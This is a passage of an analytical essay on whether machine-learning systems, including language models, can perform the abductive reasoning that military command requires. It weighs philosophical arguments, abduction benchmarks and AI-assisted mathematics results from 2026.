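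Philosophers call the first half of this the underdetermination of explanation by data. The reviewer supports it with the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in mathematical logic, but the theorem doesn't really fit. It implies that a theory with an infinite model also has models of other infinite sizes. A model here is a structure in which the theory's statements are true, and a structure in which the documents are missing does not explain why they are missing. The bank example supports the point well enough without the theorem.

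The second half of the argument is weaker. If nobody knows how to program relevance, that would show only that nobody can write it down as rules, and machine learning is meant for tasks whose rules people cannot write down. The reviewer anticipates this objection and replies that even a learning system needs a framework of knowledge that somebody has explicitly programmed. That describes a language model poorly, because it acquires its information about bank officials and zookeepers from text. Testing is needed to determine whether it then judges relevance well.

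People also seem to rely a good deal on induction to judge what is relevant. We suspect the official rather than the zookeeper partly because we know of officials who have stolen from banks but of no zookeepers who have. If people learn relevance this way, an inductive system may be acquiring some of what abduction needs.

A better argument on Larson's side is that people need little evidence to learn. The reviewer cites Noam Chomsky's observation that children acquire a language from very limited exposure. A language model trains on far more text than any child hears. Relying on so much data is a serious handicap in learning about war, because there have been few major wars and each left an incomplete record.

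### The problem of induction

The second premise draws on a puzzle raised by the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies inferences from past cases to future ones. Such inferences all assume that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot prove this, since there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change tomorrow. Experience cannot prove it either, because "it has always held so far, so it will go on holding" already assumes what it is meant to prove. Hume concluded that people make such inferences out of custom.

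The usual illustration is the black swan. Europeans had seen only white swans and treated a black one as a byword for the impossible until Dutch sailors found black swans in Australia in 1697. A single black swan was enough to disprove the claim that all swans were white, despite the thousands of white ones seen before.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian army officer Gallitelli (2025) retells a story, almost certainly untrue, about Pentagon officials in 1967 who fed a computer the numbers of American ships, tanks, helicopters and guns. They asked it when the United States would win in Vietnam and went home for the weekend. On Monday they found a card that read "You won in 1965." Gallitelli takes this as a lesson that conclusions reached by induction are never certain. The officials in the story had also counted the wrong things, which would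 have misled any form of reasoning.

The real war went much the same way. American commanders could not measure progress by ground taken, so they counted enemy dead. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and Washington learned little from the count about how determined the Viet Cong were. Gallitelli reports a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. This supports Hunter and Bowen's doubt that more data would help, though for a simpler reason than theirs: the data were false. Many human commanders and officials worked with those data for years.

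Hume's problem of induction gives the sceptics little help, because he was writing about people. If induction lacks a foundation, it lacks one for generals as well as machines, and abduction is no more secure. Current machines do have a distinctive practical weakness, which is that they can do badly on unfamiliar cases, as the tank detector did with snow. The extent of this weakness varies, and engineers can measure it.

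Abduction helps a commander make sense of a surprise after its first sign has appeared, but it cannot help him foresee one of which there is no sign. Nobody in Europe in 1690 could have inferred the black swan by abduction, because there was no odd fact to explain. Once sailors had seen one, they could ask what it was and how it came to be there.

### Does war demand abduction?

The argument depends heavily on what "abduction" means in its first premise. William Barry and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College accept Hunter and Bowen's argument and extend it to generative AI in an article for the Modern War Institute. They quote a definition of abductive logic as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". On that definition the premise is hard to deny. But the definition describes a situation that commanders share with insurers and gamblers, who often deal with the unknown by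 working out frequencies, which is induction.

Hunter and Bowen also cite Igor Douven's encyclopedia article on abduction, which uses the word in its usual sense of inference to an explanation. Only this sense connects with the other two premises, which are about kinds of inference. The argument would be invalid if it used the loose sense in the first premise and the strict sense in the others. So the claim to test is the strict one, that commanders have to infer what would explain the evidence.

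This argument has considerable merit. The Duke of Wellington, in a conversation recorded in the papers of the politician John Wilson Croker, said that the business of war was to find out what you don't know from what you do. He called this guessing what was on the other side of the hill. It requires what Lipton called a vertical inference, for example from dust, noise and a missing patrol to the troops that caused them.

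Tolstoy has Prince Andrei make a similar point in *War and Peace*. *Complex Problem Solving*, a psychological review, retells the passage, in which Andrei's friend Pierre expects war to be like chess. Andrei replies that a chess player knows what each piece can do, whereas a battalion is sometimes stronger than a division and sometimes weaker than a company. In war, one can observe some things but has to "divine" others. However, as Gallitelli points out, Tolstoy used the same comparison to belittle commanders, whose victories he attributed to soldiers, weather and luck. If he was right about that, a general's ability to divine matters less than either side in this debate supposes.

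A stronger reason is that the enemy wants to be misunderstood. Clausewitz, quoted by Johnson, wrote that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts." *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a 2026 review, identifies this as a difference between military and civilian uses of AI. An adversary may manipulate information because he expects the other side's officers to trust their machine.

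An officer facing such an enemy has to ask why he is seeing what he sees, and one possible explanation is that the enemy wants him to see it. Past frequencies will not settle the question if the enemy also knows them and is counting on them. Commanders can still get this wrong. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais. The Germans accepted the explanation the Allies had prepared for them because it fitted the evidence. War therefore calls for abduction because the enemy tries to mislead, but human beings are often bad at it.

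The third reason is that every war is new. *Meaningful human command* (2023) quotes Clausewitz's claim that nobody can construct a model of the art of war that a commander could rely on at any time, because talent and genius operate outside the rules. Clausewitz was thinking of the rulebooks of his day, so his objection applies directly to a program that follows written rules, but less clearly to one that adjusts its output to each situation.

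Shaheer Ahmad restated Hunter and Bowen's argument in April 2026 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, and gave the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as a recent example. In his account, both sides departed from their established rules of engagement, and each launched surface-to-surface missiles and one-way attack drones at the other's military infrastructure for the first time. An analyst who extrapolated from earlier crises between the two countries would have expected milder fighting.

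But only the combination was new. Other armies had used such drones and missiles against each other in the years before, and both governments had been buying them. Someone who drew on those wider cases could have considered such an exchange beforehand. How new a war is depends partly on which past cases it is compared with, and choosing those cases also takes judgement.

### Johnson's argument from Boyd

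Johnson reaches a conclusion like Hunter and Bowen's through the OODA loop, the observe-orient-decide-act cycle of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot. The important stage for Boyd was orientation, the picture of the world that a person brings to events. Genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and unfolding circumstances shape that picture. Johnson thinks officers misread Boyd when they conclude, as they often do, that whoever goes round the loop faster wins. That reading makes automation attractive.

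Orientation affects every other stage by governing what a commander notices, which options occur to him and how he acts. The results then alter his orientation. Without orientation, an observation has little meaning. A quiet night may alarm an officer who knows the opposing general but seem unremarkable to a newcomer.

Johnson argues that machine-learning systems find patterns in data but are detached from the political, cultural and organisational setting that gives the data meaning. They perform worst when data are scarce or have been tampered with. They also cannot reason abductively or reflect on their own thinking when something new happens, as people can. Johnson concludes that commanders have to supply the orientation themselves.

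Johnson's strongest example is nuclear war. No army has data on how two nuclear powers behave in a nuclear war, so a machine would have to learn from simulations that contain their designers' guesses. But no living commander has fought a nuclear war either, and generals also prepare for one with theory, exercises and simulations. The lack of data is a bigger problem for machines only if people can draw on something else, which for Johnson is orientation.

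This argument relies heavily on Boyd. Johnson himself reports that critics have called the loop unoriginal, pseudoscientific and impossible to test properly. He defends it as a helpful analogy, which is reasonable, but an analogy is weak evidence about what a machine cannot do. Boyd's list describes how people form their orientation, but it does not show whether a machine could get something that does the same job from a different source. One item on the list, previous experience, sounds a lot like what induction uses. Another, cultural tradition, survives largely in writing, which developers use to train language models.

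Johnson grants that human commanders' rules of thumb produce biases and blind spots. He claims only that the mixture of experience, emotion, culture and luck gives commanders "a sporting chance" of judging clearly, which makes the comparison with machines a matter of degree.

### Command work that needs little abduction

Much of a headquarters' work is calculation. Barry and Wilcox describe planning an infantry brigade's move from an airfield across difficult ground to its objective, with estimates for time, fuel and ammunition. This takes a talented planner several hours, but they expect a suitable AI system to do it in seconds. The task doesn't require inferring a hidden cause.

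Established procedure can make even the commander's own decision look routine. The Marine Corps Association's *How We Decide* describes the classical method, in which the staff prepares courses of action, analyses them and estimates how well it could support each. If all goes well, the commander is left with "multiple choice". This description gives the procedure slightly too much credit, because someone still has to decide what the enemy is doing and then think up the choices.

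Induction is also of some use in analysing battle itself. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to show that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help in working out how battles end. He also cites a 1988 publication of the US Congress, which warned that no mathematical model could predict the outcome of a real conflict, since factors such as leadership and morale are hard to measure. The two are compatible, because patterns across many battles can be useful even if the outcome of a particular conflict cannot be predicted.

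Johnson would answer that routine work in war does not stay routine. Logistics and standard procedures can go wrong under fire and get people killed, so he wants commanders with initiative and empathy even for this work. This is a good reason to keep a competent person nearby, but it does not show that the work needs abductive reasoning on an ordinary day.

Engineers have tried to bring the uncertain parts of command under the same kind of treatment. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* describes military decision-making as a series of choices on incomplete information, and sees many openings for machines to support it. A standard way to model such a series is the partially observable Markov decision process. The designers list the possible situations *s*, and the program keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for each. After it takes an action *a* and receives a report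 *o*, it updates those probabilities:

$$b'(s')\propto P(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum accounts for the possibility that the situation has changed from *s* to *s′* since the last report, and the factor in front is the probability of receiving the new report if the situation is now *s′*. This is Bayes' rule applied to an enemy who moves between reports. The program then chooses the action with the best expected result over future moves.

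The method is well suited to uncertain demand for spare parts, one of the review's own examples, because demand can only be higher or lower. It can also do much of the work of choosing among explanations of enemy intentions, but like the staff's table of hypotheses, it cannot add deception to the list.

A commander may also be right to act against the best explanation. Suppose he thinks an attack is four times as likely to be a diversion as the main effort, so the probability *p* of a main attack is 0.2. Sending the reserve against a diversion would cost him *C* in wasted effort. Holding it back from a main attack would cost *L*. Sending it has the lower expected cost when

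$$pL>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+L}$$

If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 0.1, and he should send the reserve even though he believes the attack is probably a diversion. The decision depends on probabilities and on what he is prepared to lose, and he would have chosen wrongly if he had picked the single best explanation. Somebody still used abduction at one point, in thinking that this might be the main attack.

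### Whether some abduction is enough

In a passage that Barry and Wilcox quote, Hunter and Bowen write that command decisions require "multiple kinds of logical inference", together with "the good judgement to know when to use each one", so they do not claim that commanders use abduction alone. Gallitelli goes further and says that military intelligence is founded on deduction, for example from the enemy's doctrine, and on induction from his recent operations. He adds that both rely on the past and may fail when an enemy acts unconventionally. The defensible version of the first premise is therefore that some command decisions need abduction at some point.

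Together with the other two premises, this version is enough to rule out a machine that makes every decision unsupervised. The moments that need abduction may be rare, but they tend to decide campaigns. A machine that got ninety-five decisions in a hundred right would still be a dangerous commander if it treated the other five like the rest.

The weaker premise does not rule out much else. In their abstract, Hunter and Bowen oppose predictions that AI will assist command decisions as well as predictions that it will make them, but this premise does not support their case against assistance. If a plan needs one abductive step, a person can take that step and leave the fuel tables to the machine. To show that machines have little use even as assistants, one would have to show that all of the work involves abduction that cannot be separated out.

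Boyd's account of orientation gives the best support for the argument that machine learning cannot command. Whether a report is interesting depends on the explanations a person has in mind, so a program that filters reports without understanding explanations might discard a report about dummy tanks. Any headquarters that sees only filtered reports faces this danger, but can reduce it to some extent, for example by having people read a sample of what the filter rejects.

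*From Reliability to Fit*, written by colleagues of Barry and Wilcox at the US Army War College, describes new Army command systems in which machines take on a larger share of sorting data, spotting anomalies and "generating candidate explanations", while people concentrate on what the picture means, how risky it is and what to do. Generating candidate explanations is the first half of abduction, so if the description is accurate, the Army is giving machines part of the task that Hunter and Bowen argue they cannot do. US Army War College Press nevertheless agrees with the sceptics about replacement. In its foreword to *Fighting with Data* (2026), it expects no advantage from replacing military judgement with faster computation, and puts its hopes in systems that keep people responsible and make uncertainty visible.

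Any such division of labour needs someone or something to notice when a decision has stopped being routine. Hunter and Bowen assign this to human judgement. A program can help a little by raising an alarm when the evidence is improbable under every explanation on its list, but an enemy who deceives well will supply evidence that fits one of them. People miss these moments too, as the Allied staffs did before the Ardennes, so a machine would need to be only about as good at abduction as the commander it replaces.

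Whether it could be depends on the other two premises. The second is open to doubt because a model that learned its parameters by induction may do something other than induction in a new situation. The third is open to doubt because, if Gilbert Harman was right that sound induction is a special case of inference to the best explanation, a system that does induction well is already making some inferences of that kind.

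## Whether machine-learning systems can reason abductively

Hunter and Bowen's second premise, that machine learning rests on induction, fairly describes training, which adjusts a model's parameters to fit past cases so that it will do well on new ones. But their argument works only if the finished model can do nothing except induction, and that does not follow from how it was trained. A child who learns long division from worked examples has generalised from cases, but when she then divides 4,368 by 12 she is deducing, because the answer must be 364 if she carries out every step correctly.

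### Training method and capability

Language models look like a harder case, since most of their training consists of predicting the next token, repeated tens of trillions of times according to *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026).

Predicting text well can require more than knowing which words tend to follow which. Suppose the training text includes an inquiry into a warehouse fire, with twenty pages of evidence followed by the words "the cause of the fire was". The cause of that fire appears nowhere else, so a model that can infer it from the evidence will have a lower loss than one that cannot. Training therefore favours any internal procedure that makes this inference, but does not guarantee that the model will develop one, because it could do tolerably well by predicting "an electrical fault" every time.

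The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses, and both from the physical parts that carry it out. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies this distinction to language models. Their problem is predicting the next token, but knowing this does not tell us what procedure they have learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that at any level where an AI is a predictor of tokens, a person is a predictor of sensations. That comparison depends on a theory of the brain that not everyone accepts, but the distinction between problem and procedure holds without it.

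This objection shows only that the sceptics cannot infer a model's limits from its training method. It does not show that a model can reason abductively, since an image classifier undergoes much the same kind of training and cannot propose an explanation. Finding out whether a particular model can do so therefore requires testing it after training.

### The reply that models only recombine

Sceptics can reasonably reply that a language model has processed more explanations than anyone could read in a lifetime, so when it seems to infer one, it may only be recombining what people have written. Given the silent radios and the dummy tanks, it would suggest deception because so many books describe the dummy tanks of 1944.

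That would be enough for a staff that had not thought of deception. Most of the explanations a commander needs are familiar, and people recombine known ideas too. Adams and Leverrier explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing another planet, and they already knew of seven. The reply is stronger when a war produces something with no precedent in the library.

The objection that machines only recombine old ideas is untestable if every new arrangement of those ideas counts as recombination. No discovery by a machine could then refute it, and it would also apply to Darwin. To make the objection testable, a sceptic has to say in advance which explanations a machine will fail to reach.

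A test that separated the two views would have to use cases whose explanation is missing from the model's training text. The model would have to propose the explanation itself rather than pick it from a list, and the answer would have to be checked by something other than its resemblance to what a person wrote. The early evidence should also fit a stock explanation that later evidence contradicts, because a system that follows the evidence will then drop that explanation, while one that repeats familiar stories may not. The tests researchers have built so far each meet some of these conditions.

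### Choosing an explanation and proposing one

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that combines 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medical diagnosis, detective stories, formal logic, materials science and computer security. None of the datasets is military. The paper tests eight language models on the benchmark. Four are mid-sized or light (Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-27B), and four are small enough to run on a local machine.

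In 21 of the datasets, the model gets all the evidence at once. In one, it gets the evidence in stages that it cannot influence. In the other five, it has to obtain evidence through questions or tests.

| Dataset | How evidence arrives | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | All at once | Chooses between two explanations | 84.5% |
| ART | All at once | Writes an explanation | 38.2% |
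| e-CARE | All at once | Chooses between two explanations | 82.8% |
| e-CARE | All at once | Writes an explanation | 47.5% |
| AthenaBench | In instalments | Names the group behind a cyberattack | 19.8% |
| VivaBench | On request | Diagnoses a patient | 34.2% |
| Cloud-OpsBench | On request | Finds the fault in a computer system | 2.8% |

ART and e-CARE allow the cleanest comparison between choosing an answer and writing one, because each uses the same kind of material for both tasks. An ART item gives the beginning and end of a very short story. In one, a man's wife has a public holiday off work, and the couple end the day with a relaxing evening on the couch. The model either chooses between two accounts of what happened in between (they cycled at the lake, or they had no time to do anything) or writes its own.

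The gap between 84.5% and 38.2% is partly due to scoring. A model that picked at random would get half of the two-option items right. If models either know the answer or guess, removing the lucky guesses lowers the ART score for choosing to 69% and the e-CARE score to about 66%.

The scores for written explanations are probably too low, because another language model judged each one against a single reference answer. If the reference says the couple went cycling and the model writes that they spent the day moving furniture, the judge is likely to mark the answer wrong, even though moving furniture explains the evening on the couch just as well. *GEAR* (He and colleagues) estimated that marking against one reference answer rejects around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses. That figure comes from puzzles about rules and may not apply to stories, but the bias will be in the same direction.

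Proposing an explanation is very likely still harder than choosing one from a list known to contain the answer, and an enemy provides no such list.

Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that returns a choice with probabilities but no explanation. On short items it performed about as well as the language models, scoring 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE. On long detective mysteries it scored 36.0%, compared with 73.3% for the best language model. A high score on short selection items is therefore weak evidence that a system can weigh a large body of evidence, as an intelligence staff must.

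The models' written working gives some idea of how they fail. In one mystery, somebody steals a signed book. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.6-Luna treated a note tucked into chapter 16 as proof against a character called Rusty, then interpreted everything else as support for that conclusion. In another attempt, it used the same events to correctly identify Uncle Ezra, the only person who controlled the hiding place. The model could therefore find the right explanation, but not reliably. Its error resembles that of Davey's angry tenant, who blamed the first plausible flatmate and looked no further.

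Asking the models to write out their working helped when they had to derive the answer by linking premises. On one set of logic problems, it raised the score of Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, from 13.3% to 68.0%. It often lowered scores when the models had to propose an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna's score on proposing mechanisms in materials research fell from 76.7% to 64.7%. Wrong answers also tended to come with long working, although hard cases may explain both.

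### Changing an explanation when new evidence arrives

Commanders seldom get all the evidence at once, so the cybersecurity task is the closest of the 27 to their situation. In each case, the model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the profile, motives, techniques and past incidents of a hacking group, such as APT28 (also known as Sednit). The evidence arrives over four to six turns, and after each turn the model has to name the group responsible.

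In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the models gave the same name at every turn, and that name was usually wrong. They went from a wrong first answer to a right last one in only seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two. The published scores imply that about 326 episodes began with a wrong name, so the models corrected roughly 2% of their initial mistakes. Changing answers more often did not help by itself. The smallest model changed its answer in 48% of episodes and never reached the right group.

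Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. This is plausible, but lack of knowledge could produce much the same numbers. A model that knows little about a group cannot name it any better after twenty clues than after four. Each turn also showed the model its own earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them. To separate anchoring from lack of knowledge, one would need cases in which the model demonstrably knows the right group but the first few clues point to another.

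If the anchoring is real, it is a serious defect in a military adviser, though the Allied command showed the same defect in the first days of the Ardennes attack. Nobody gave the hacking cases to human analysts, so it is unknown whether analysts would have corrected 2% of their mistakes or 50%.

### Asking for the right evidence

In the tasks where a model had to ask for evidence, the best score on VivaBench, which simulates an oral examination in medicine, was 58.0%. On Cloud-OpsBench, where the model investigates a faulty computer system, the best score was 10.0%, and four of the eight models solved nothing.

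Only 35% of episodes opened with a question or test that the judge considered relevant to the true answer. Those episodes ended with a correct diagnosis 39.7% of the time, against 16.6% for the others. This does not prove that a good opening question causes a good diagnosis, since a model that understands a case will do better at both. The share of relevant questions fell over the course of an episode, from 52% to 25% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of that fall occurs because easy cases finish early, leaving the hard ones.

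A headquarters does the same job when it decides where to send its patrols, and models that ask increasingly irrelevant questions would waste them.

### Limits of the benchmark

None of the eight models behind these results was among the strongest available in November 2026. In the tasks with instalments or questions, Salimi and colleagues also switched off the models' native reasoning, the long working that many current models do before they answer. One model does not allow this, so they set its reasoning to the minimum. The models did worst on these tasks, where one would expect reasoning to help most.

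Only 50 cases came from each dataset, and the models attempted the instalment and question tasks only once. A score of 44% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so Gemini's 44% to 30% lead over GPT-5.6-Luna in the hacking task could be due to chance. The pooled figures are more reliable. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, played the patient or examiner in three of the medical tasks. Nobody systematically measured how often the judging model was right.

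The choice of datasets also lowers the scores. Salimi and colleagues left out datasets on which current models already scored near the maximum. That is sensible in a benchmark meant to measure progress, but it means the averages describe performance on tasks that are still difficult for models, not on abductive tasks in general.

### Reasoning models and human scores

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) includes a human baseline and models with their reasoning switched on, both of which AbductionBench lacks. Arthur recruited 127 people online and gave each 40 items from a pool of 160 ART items, then dropped seven who had answered implausibly fast or taken far too long, leaving 120. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped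 up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. Seven reasoning models got the same 160 items and much the same instructions.

People chose the intended answer 78.8% of the time. They averaged 82.5% on the items that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. For these averages to be consistent, R1 must have answered about 89% of the items correctly. Arthur asked participants to be quick as well as accurate, and careful readers would probably have scored higher. Even so, a reasoning model is at least in the human range on short selection items, whereas people consistently did better in most of the earlier studies that Arthur reviews.

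He takes the shared pattern of errors as evidence against memorisation. If the models had stored the answers from their training text, they should have been close to perfect, and their mistakes would not have fallen on the items that people find hard. The reasoning models also wrote more on the items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55 after allowing for item length.

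This counts against the crudest version of the sceptics' reply, but not against a subtler one. A system that had absorbed the typical judgements of many people would also do worse on the items that people find hard. Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because an item that splits people almost evenly may have no clearly better answer.

Similarity to human reasoning is not always desirable. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models show belief bias, the tendency to judge an inference by whether its conclusion is believable, in both abduction and deduction. If a commander wrongly believes the enemy is beaten, such a model could reinforce the mistake with a well-written argument for it.

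The rule-finding puzzles in *GEAR* need neither a single reference answer nor a model to judge the answers. *GEAR* runs every proposed rule as a program and checks whether it reproduces the observations. Nine models proposed 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 puzzles, and 17,835 of them reproduced all the observations. Most of the rest contradicted at least one observation, and 4,346 were not usable programs.

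The proportion depends partly on the procedure, because each model continued with a puzzle until it had produced three bad hypotheses. On average, a model found only 1.3 fitting hypotheses before then. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, found roughly two to four more per puzzle than the other models.

Size alone helped little with variety. Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, proposed less varied explanations than models with seven or nine billion. This gives some support to Hunter and Bowen's view that more computing power will not produce abduction. But o1 and o4-mini, which are also machine-learning systems, did better than the others. He et al. suspect that training data and method matter more than size. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

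None of these scores shows what happens inside a model. Salimi and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to February 2026, warn that higher accuracy does not necessarily imply genuine explanatory inference, and they criticise the field for relying on tests with one question and one answer. The warning is sound, though it also applies to examinations for people. A headquarters needs to know whether a model will still perform well on unfamiliar cases, and test material such as short stories about renaissance fairs is poor evidence of that.

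### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are unfamiliar by definition, since nobody has written down a solution. AI systems solved a great many of them in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, by July there was already an "existence proof" that AI could contribute significantly to research mathematics. Its examples include a result on the unit distance problem, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points.

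On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians and machines resolved 95 of the 300 most prominent open problems on djbinder's ranking during 2026. *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (Techno | Phil | oSoph, 2026) quotes his count, in which AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 of these and people alone resolved seven.

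A finished proof is a deduction, but to find one, a mathematician has to guess some intermediate result or method from which the theorem would follow. This guess has the shape of Peirce's schema, because if it were true, the theorem would be a matter of course. The likeness is imperfect, because an intermediate result is a step in an argument, whereas an enemy's plan is a hidden cause of what the patrols see. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that models can generate hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that they can make Lipton's vertical inferences.

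One of the October results shows that generation can involve giving up an approach on which everyone is stuck. Hilbert's tenth problem, in the version for fractions, is whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the problem for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers inside the fractions with the right kind of formula. OpenAI's model proved the result without such a definition.

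Such proofs are, to a considerable extent, recombination. Another October result shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on its originality, and the proof's own text presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls those solutions "deeply creative" and remarks that mathematicians also have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "clever new ideas"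 in all 372 papers.

If recombining known methods can settle questions that specialists could not answer for decades, then being able only to recombine is no longer much of a limitation. The sceptics' reply implied that machines would stay within what people had already explained, but machines have gone beyond that in mathematics.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) quotes his colleague Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", with theorems only a part of it. A machine could prove many theorems using existing concepts and still contribute few new ones. The events of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence that machines can perform Darwin's kind of abduction, which introduces a new kind of explanation. They better support the claim that machines can perform the kind that found Neptune, which is the kind commanders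 mostly need.

### Cheap checking

Wrong guesses do far less harm in mathematics than in war. Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* argues that models solving mathematical problems take "a lot of shots in the dark" and check the results, so induction can "simulate" abduction through many attempts. It describes language models as otherwise poor at abduction.

OpenAI's October figures fit this description fairly well. According to Leech and colleagues, the model had about 4,000 problems to work on and produced results on 372, or 9%. Its failures on the rest were harmless, as failed attempts at a proof are. A typical result took computing time worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. Of the 372 problems, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

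The arithmetic of guessing explains why checking matters so much. If each guess has a probability *p* of being right and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* guesses is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 500 independent guesses is right is over 99%. A perfect checker can pick out the right one, so a system with a checker is almost certain to succeed. Without a checker, a guess picked at random from the 500 still has a 1% chance of being right.

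Most real checks fall between those extremes. Suppose a check accepts a right guess with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. The probability that an accepted guess is right is then

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, this is about 8%. Of the 500 guesses, four or five right ones and about fifty wrong ones pass the check. If *f* falls to 0.001, the figure rises to 90%. The number of guesses does not appear in the formula, because making ten times as many would multiply both the right and the wrong survivors by ten. So where checking is poor, Hunter and Bowen are right that more computing power will not close the gap, as long as it produces only more guesses and not better guesses or better checks.

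### Checking explanations in war

Some military guesses are easy to check. A program can verify that a road will bear a division's vehicles, that a plan has enough fuel, and that a proposed explanation contradicts none of the confirmed reports. A machine that produced a thousand march tables and discarded the impossible ones would work much as it does in mathematics.

The enemy's intention is harder to check. Checking it requires patrols, aircraft or agents, which take time, may risk lives and can reveal what the headquarters suspects. The headquarters can be certain that an attack is coming only when it begins. A commander therefore cannot rely on a method that is right about 9% of problems and leaves him to discover the errors by trial.

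The enemy can also tamper with the check. In the formula, *f* is the chance that a false explanation passes, and a deception plan aims to raise that chance for one particular explanation. In the Calais deception of 1944, *f* was close to one for the false hypothesis that mattered most. Mathematicians face nothing comparable, because no one plants false theorems to mislead them.

Squishy Computer, whose author works on strategic foresight, suggests substitutes for a formal check in fields that lack one, such as having a second language model judge the guesses, which can approach the standard of a human judge. The essay acknowledges that human judges are sometimes wrong and recommends tying the model's judgements to outside evidence wherever possible. In war, a second model with the same training as the first would probably share its blind spots, so a deception that fooled one would be likely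 to fool the other.

Another of its suggestions suits a headquarters better. A model could search a library of known mechanisms, work out what else should be true if each one were operating, and look for evidence for and against each. This would give effective abduction over a closed set of explanations. Much of what an intelligence staff sees can be explained from a fairly closed set, and a model with a library of past deceptions would have added the missing row to the staff's table as soon as a patrol found the dummy tanks.

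Proposing explanations is also useful without a good way to check them, so long as people decide what to do about them. A staff officer can dismiss a silly suggestion in a few minutes, but missing the right explanation can lose a campaign. A machine whose suggestions were wrong nine times in ten could therefore still be useful, though it would be dangerous if it could commit the reserve based on the explanation it ranked highest.

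### The second and third premises

The October proofs refute the second premise in the form that Hunter and Bowen need. A system that developers had trained by fitting it to data produced valid deductions that nobody had written before, and a computer checked many of them line by line. Even if machine learning rests on induction, the trained system is not limited to it. The evidence on abduction is less complete, but it also suggests that trained systems can do more than induction. Models choose between short explanations about as well as people do, and they propose new ones of uneven quality.

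The third premise, that neither form of inference can replace the other, may be true in logic and still not limit machines. Where guesses are easy to check, a machine can make many learned guesses, check each one strictly, and find the explanations that abduction was supposed to provide. A sceptic can answer that this is not real abduction because the machine understands nothing. But commanders need the right explanation in time, and if a lack of understanding matters, it should lead to worse explanations in unfamiliar cases, which researchers can measure.

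The remaining objection concerns reliability. In war, checks on an explanation are slow and the enemy corrupts them, so a machine would have to be good at abandoning an explanation that planted evidence supports. The only direct evidence, from the hacking cases, is discouraging, but it comes from lightweight models with their reasoning switched off. A fair trial would give staff officers and the strongest models the same stream of reports, some of them deliberately false, and measure how long each took to abandon the explanation that the false reports supported.

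## What success at games shows about war

Without such a trial, optimists have pointed to games, where people and machines compete under the same rules and one of them wins. Hunter and Bowen find this argument in two books on the future of war, Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot* and John Arquilla's *Bitskrieg*. How well the argument holds depends on whether a commander would have what the programs needed to win.

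### How Deep Blue and AlphaGo played

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mostly by searching and with very little machine learning. It tried its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on for many moves ahead, checking up to 200 million positions a second. At the end of each sequence, it scored the position with a formula that engineers had largely written and tuned by hand. It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

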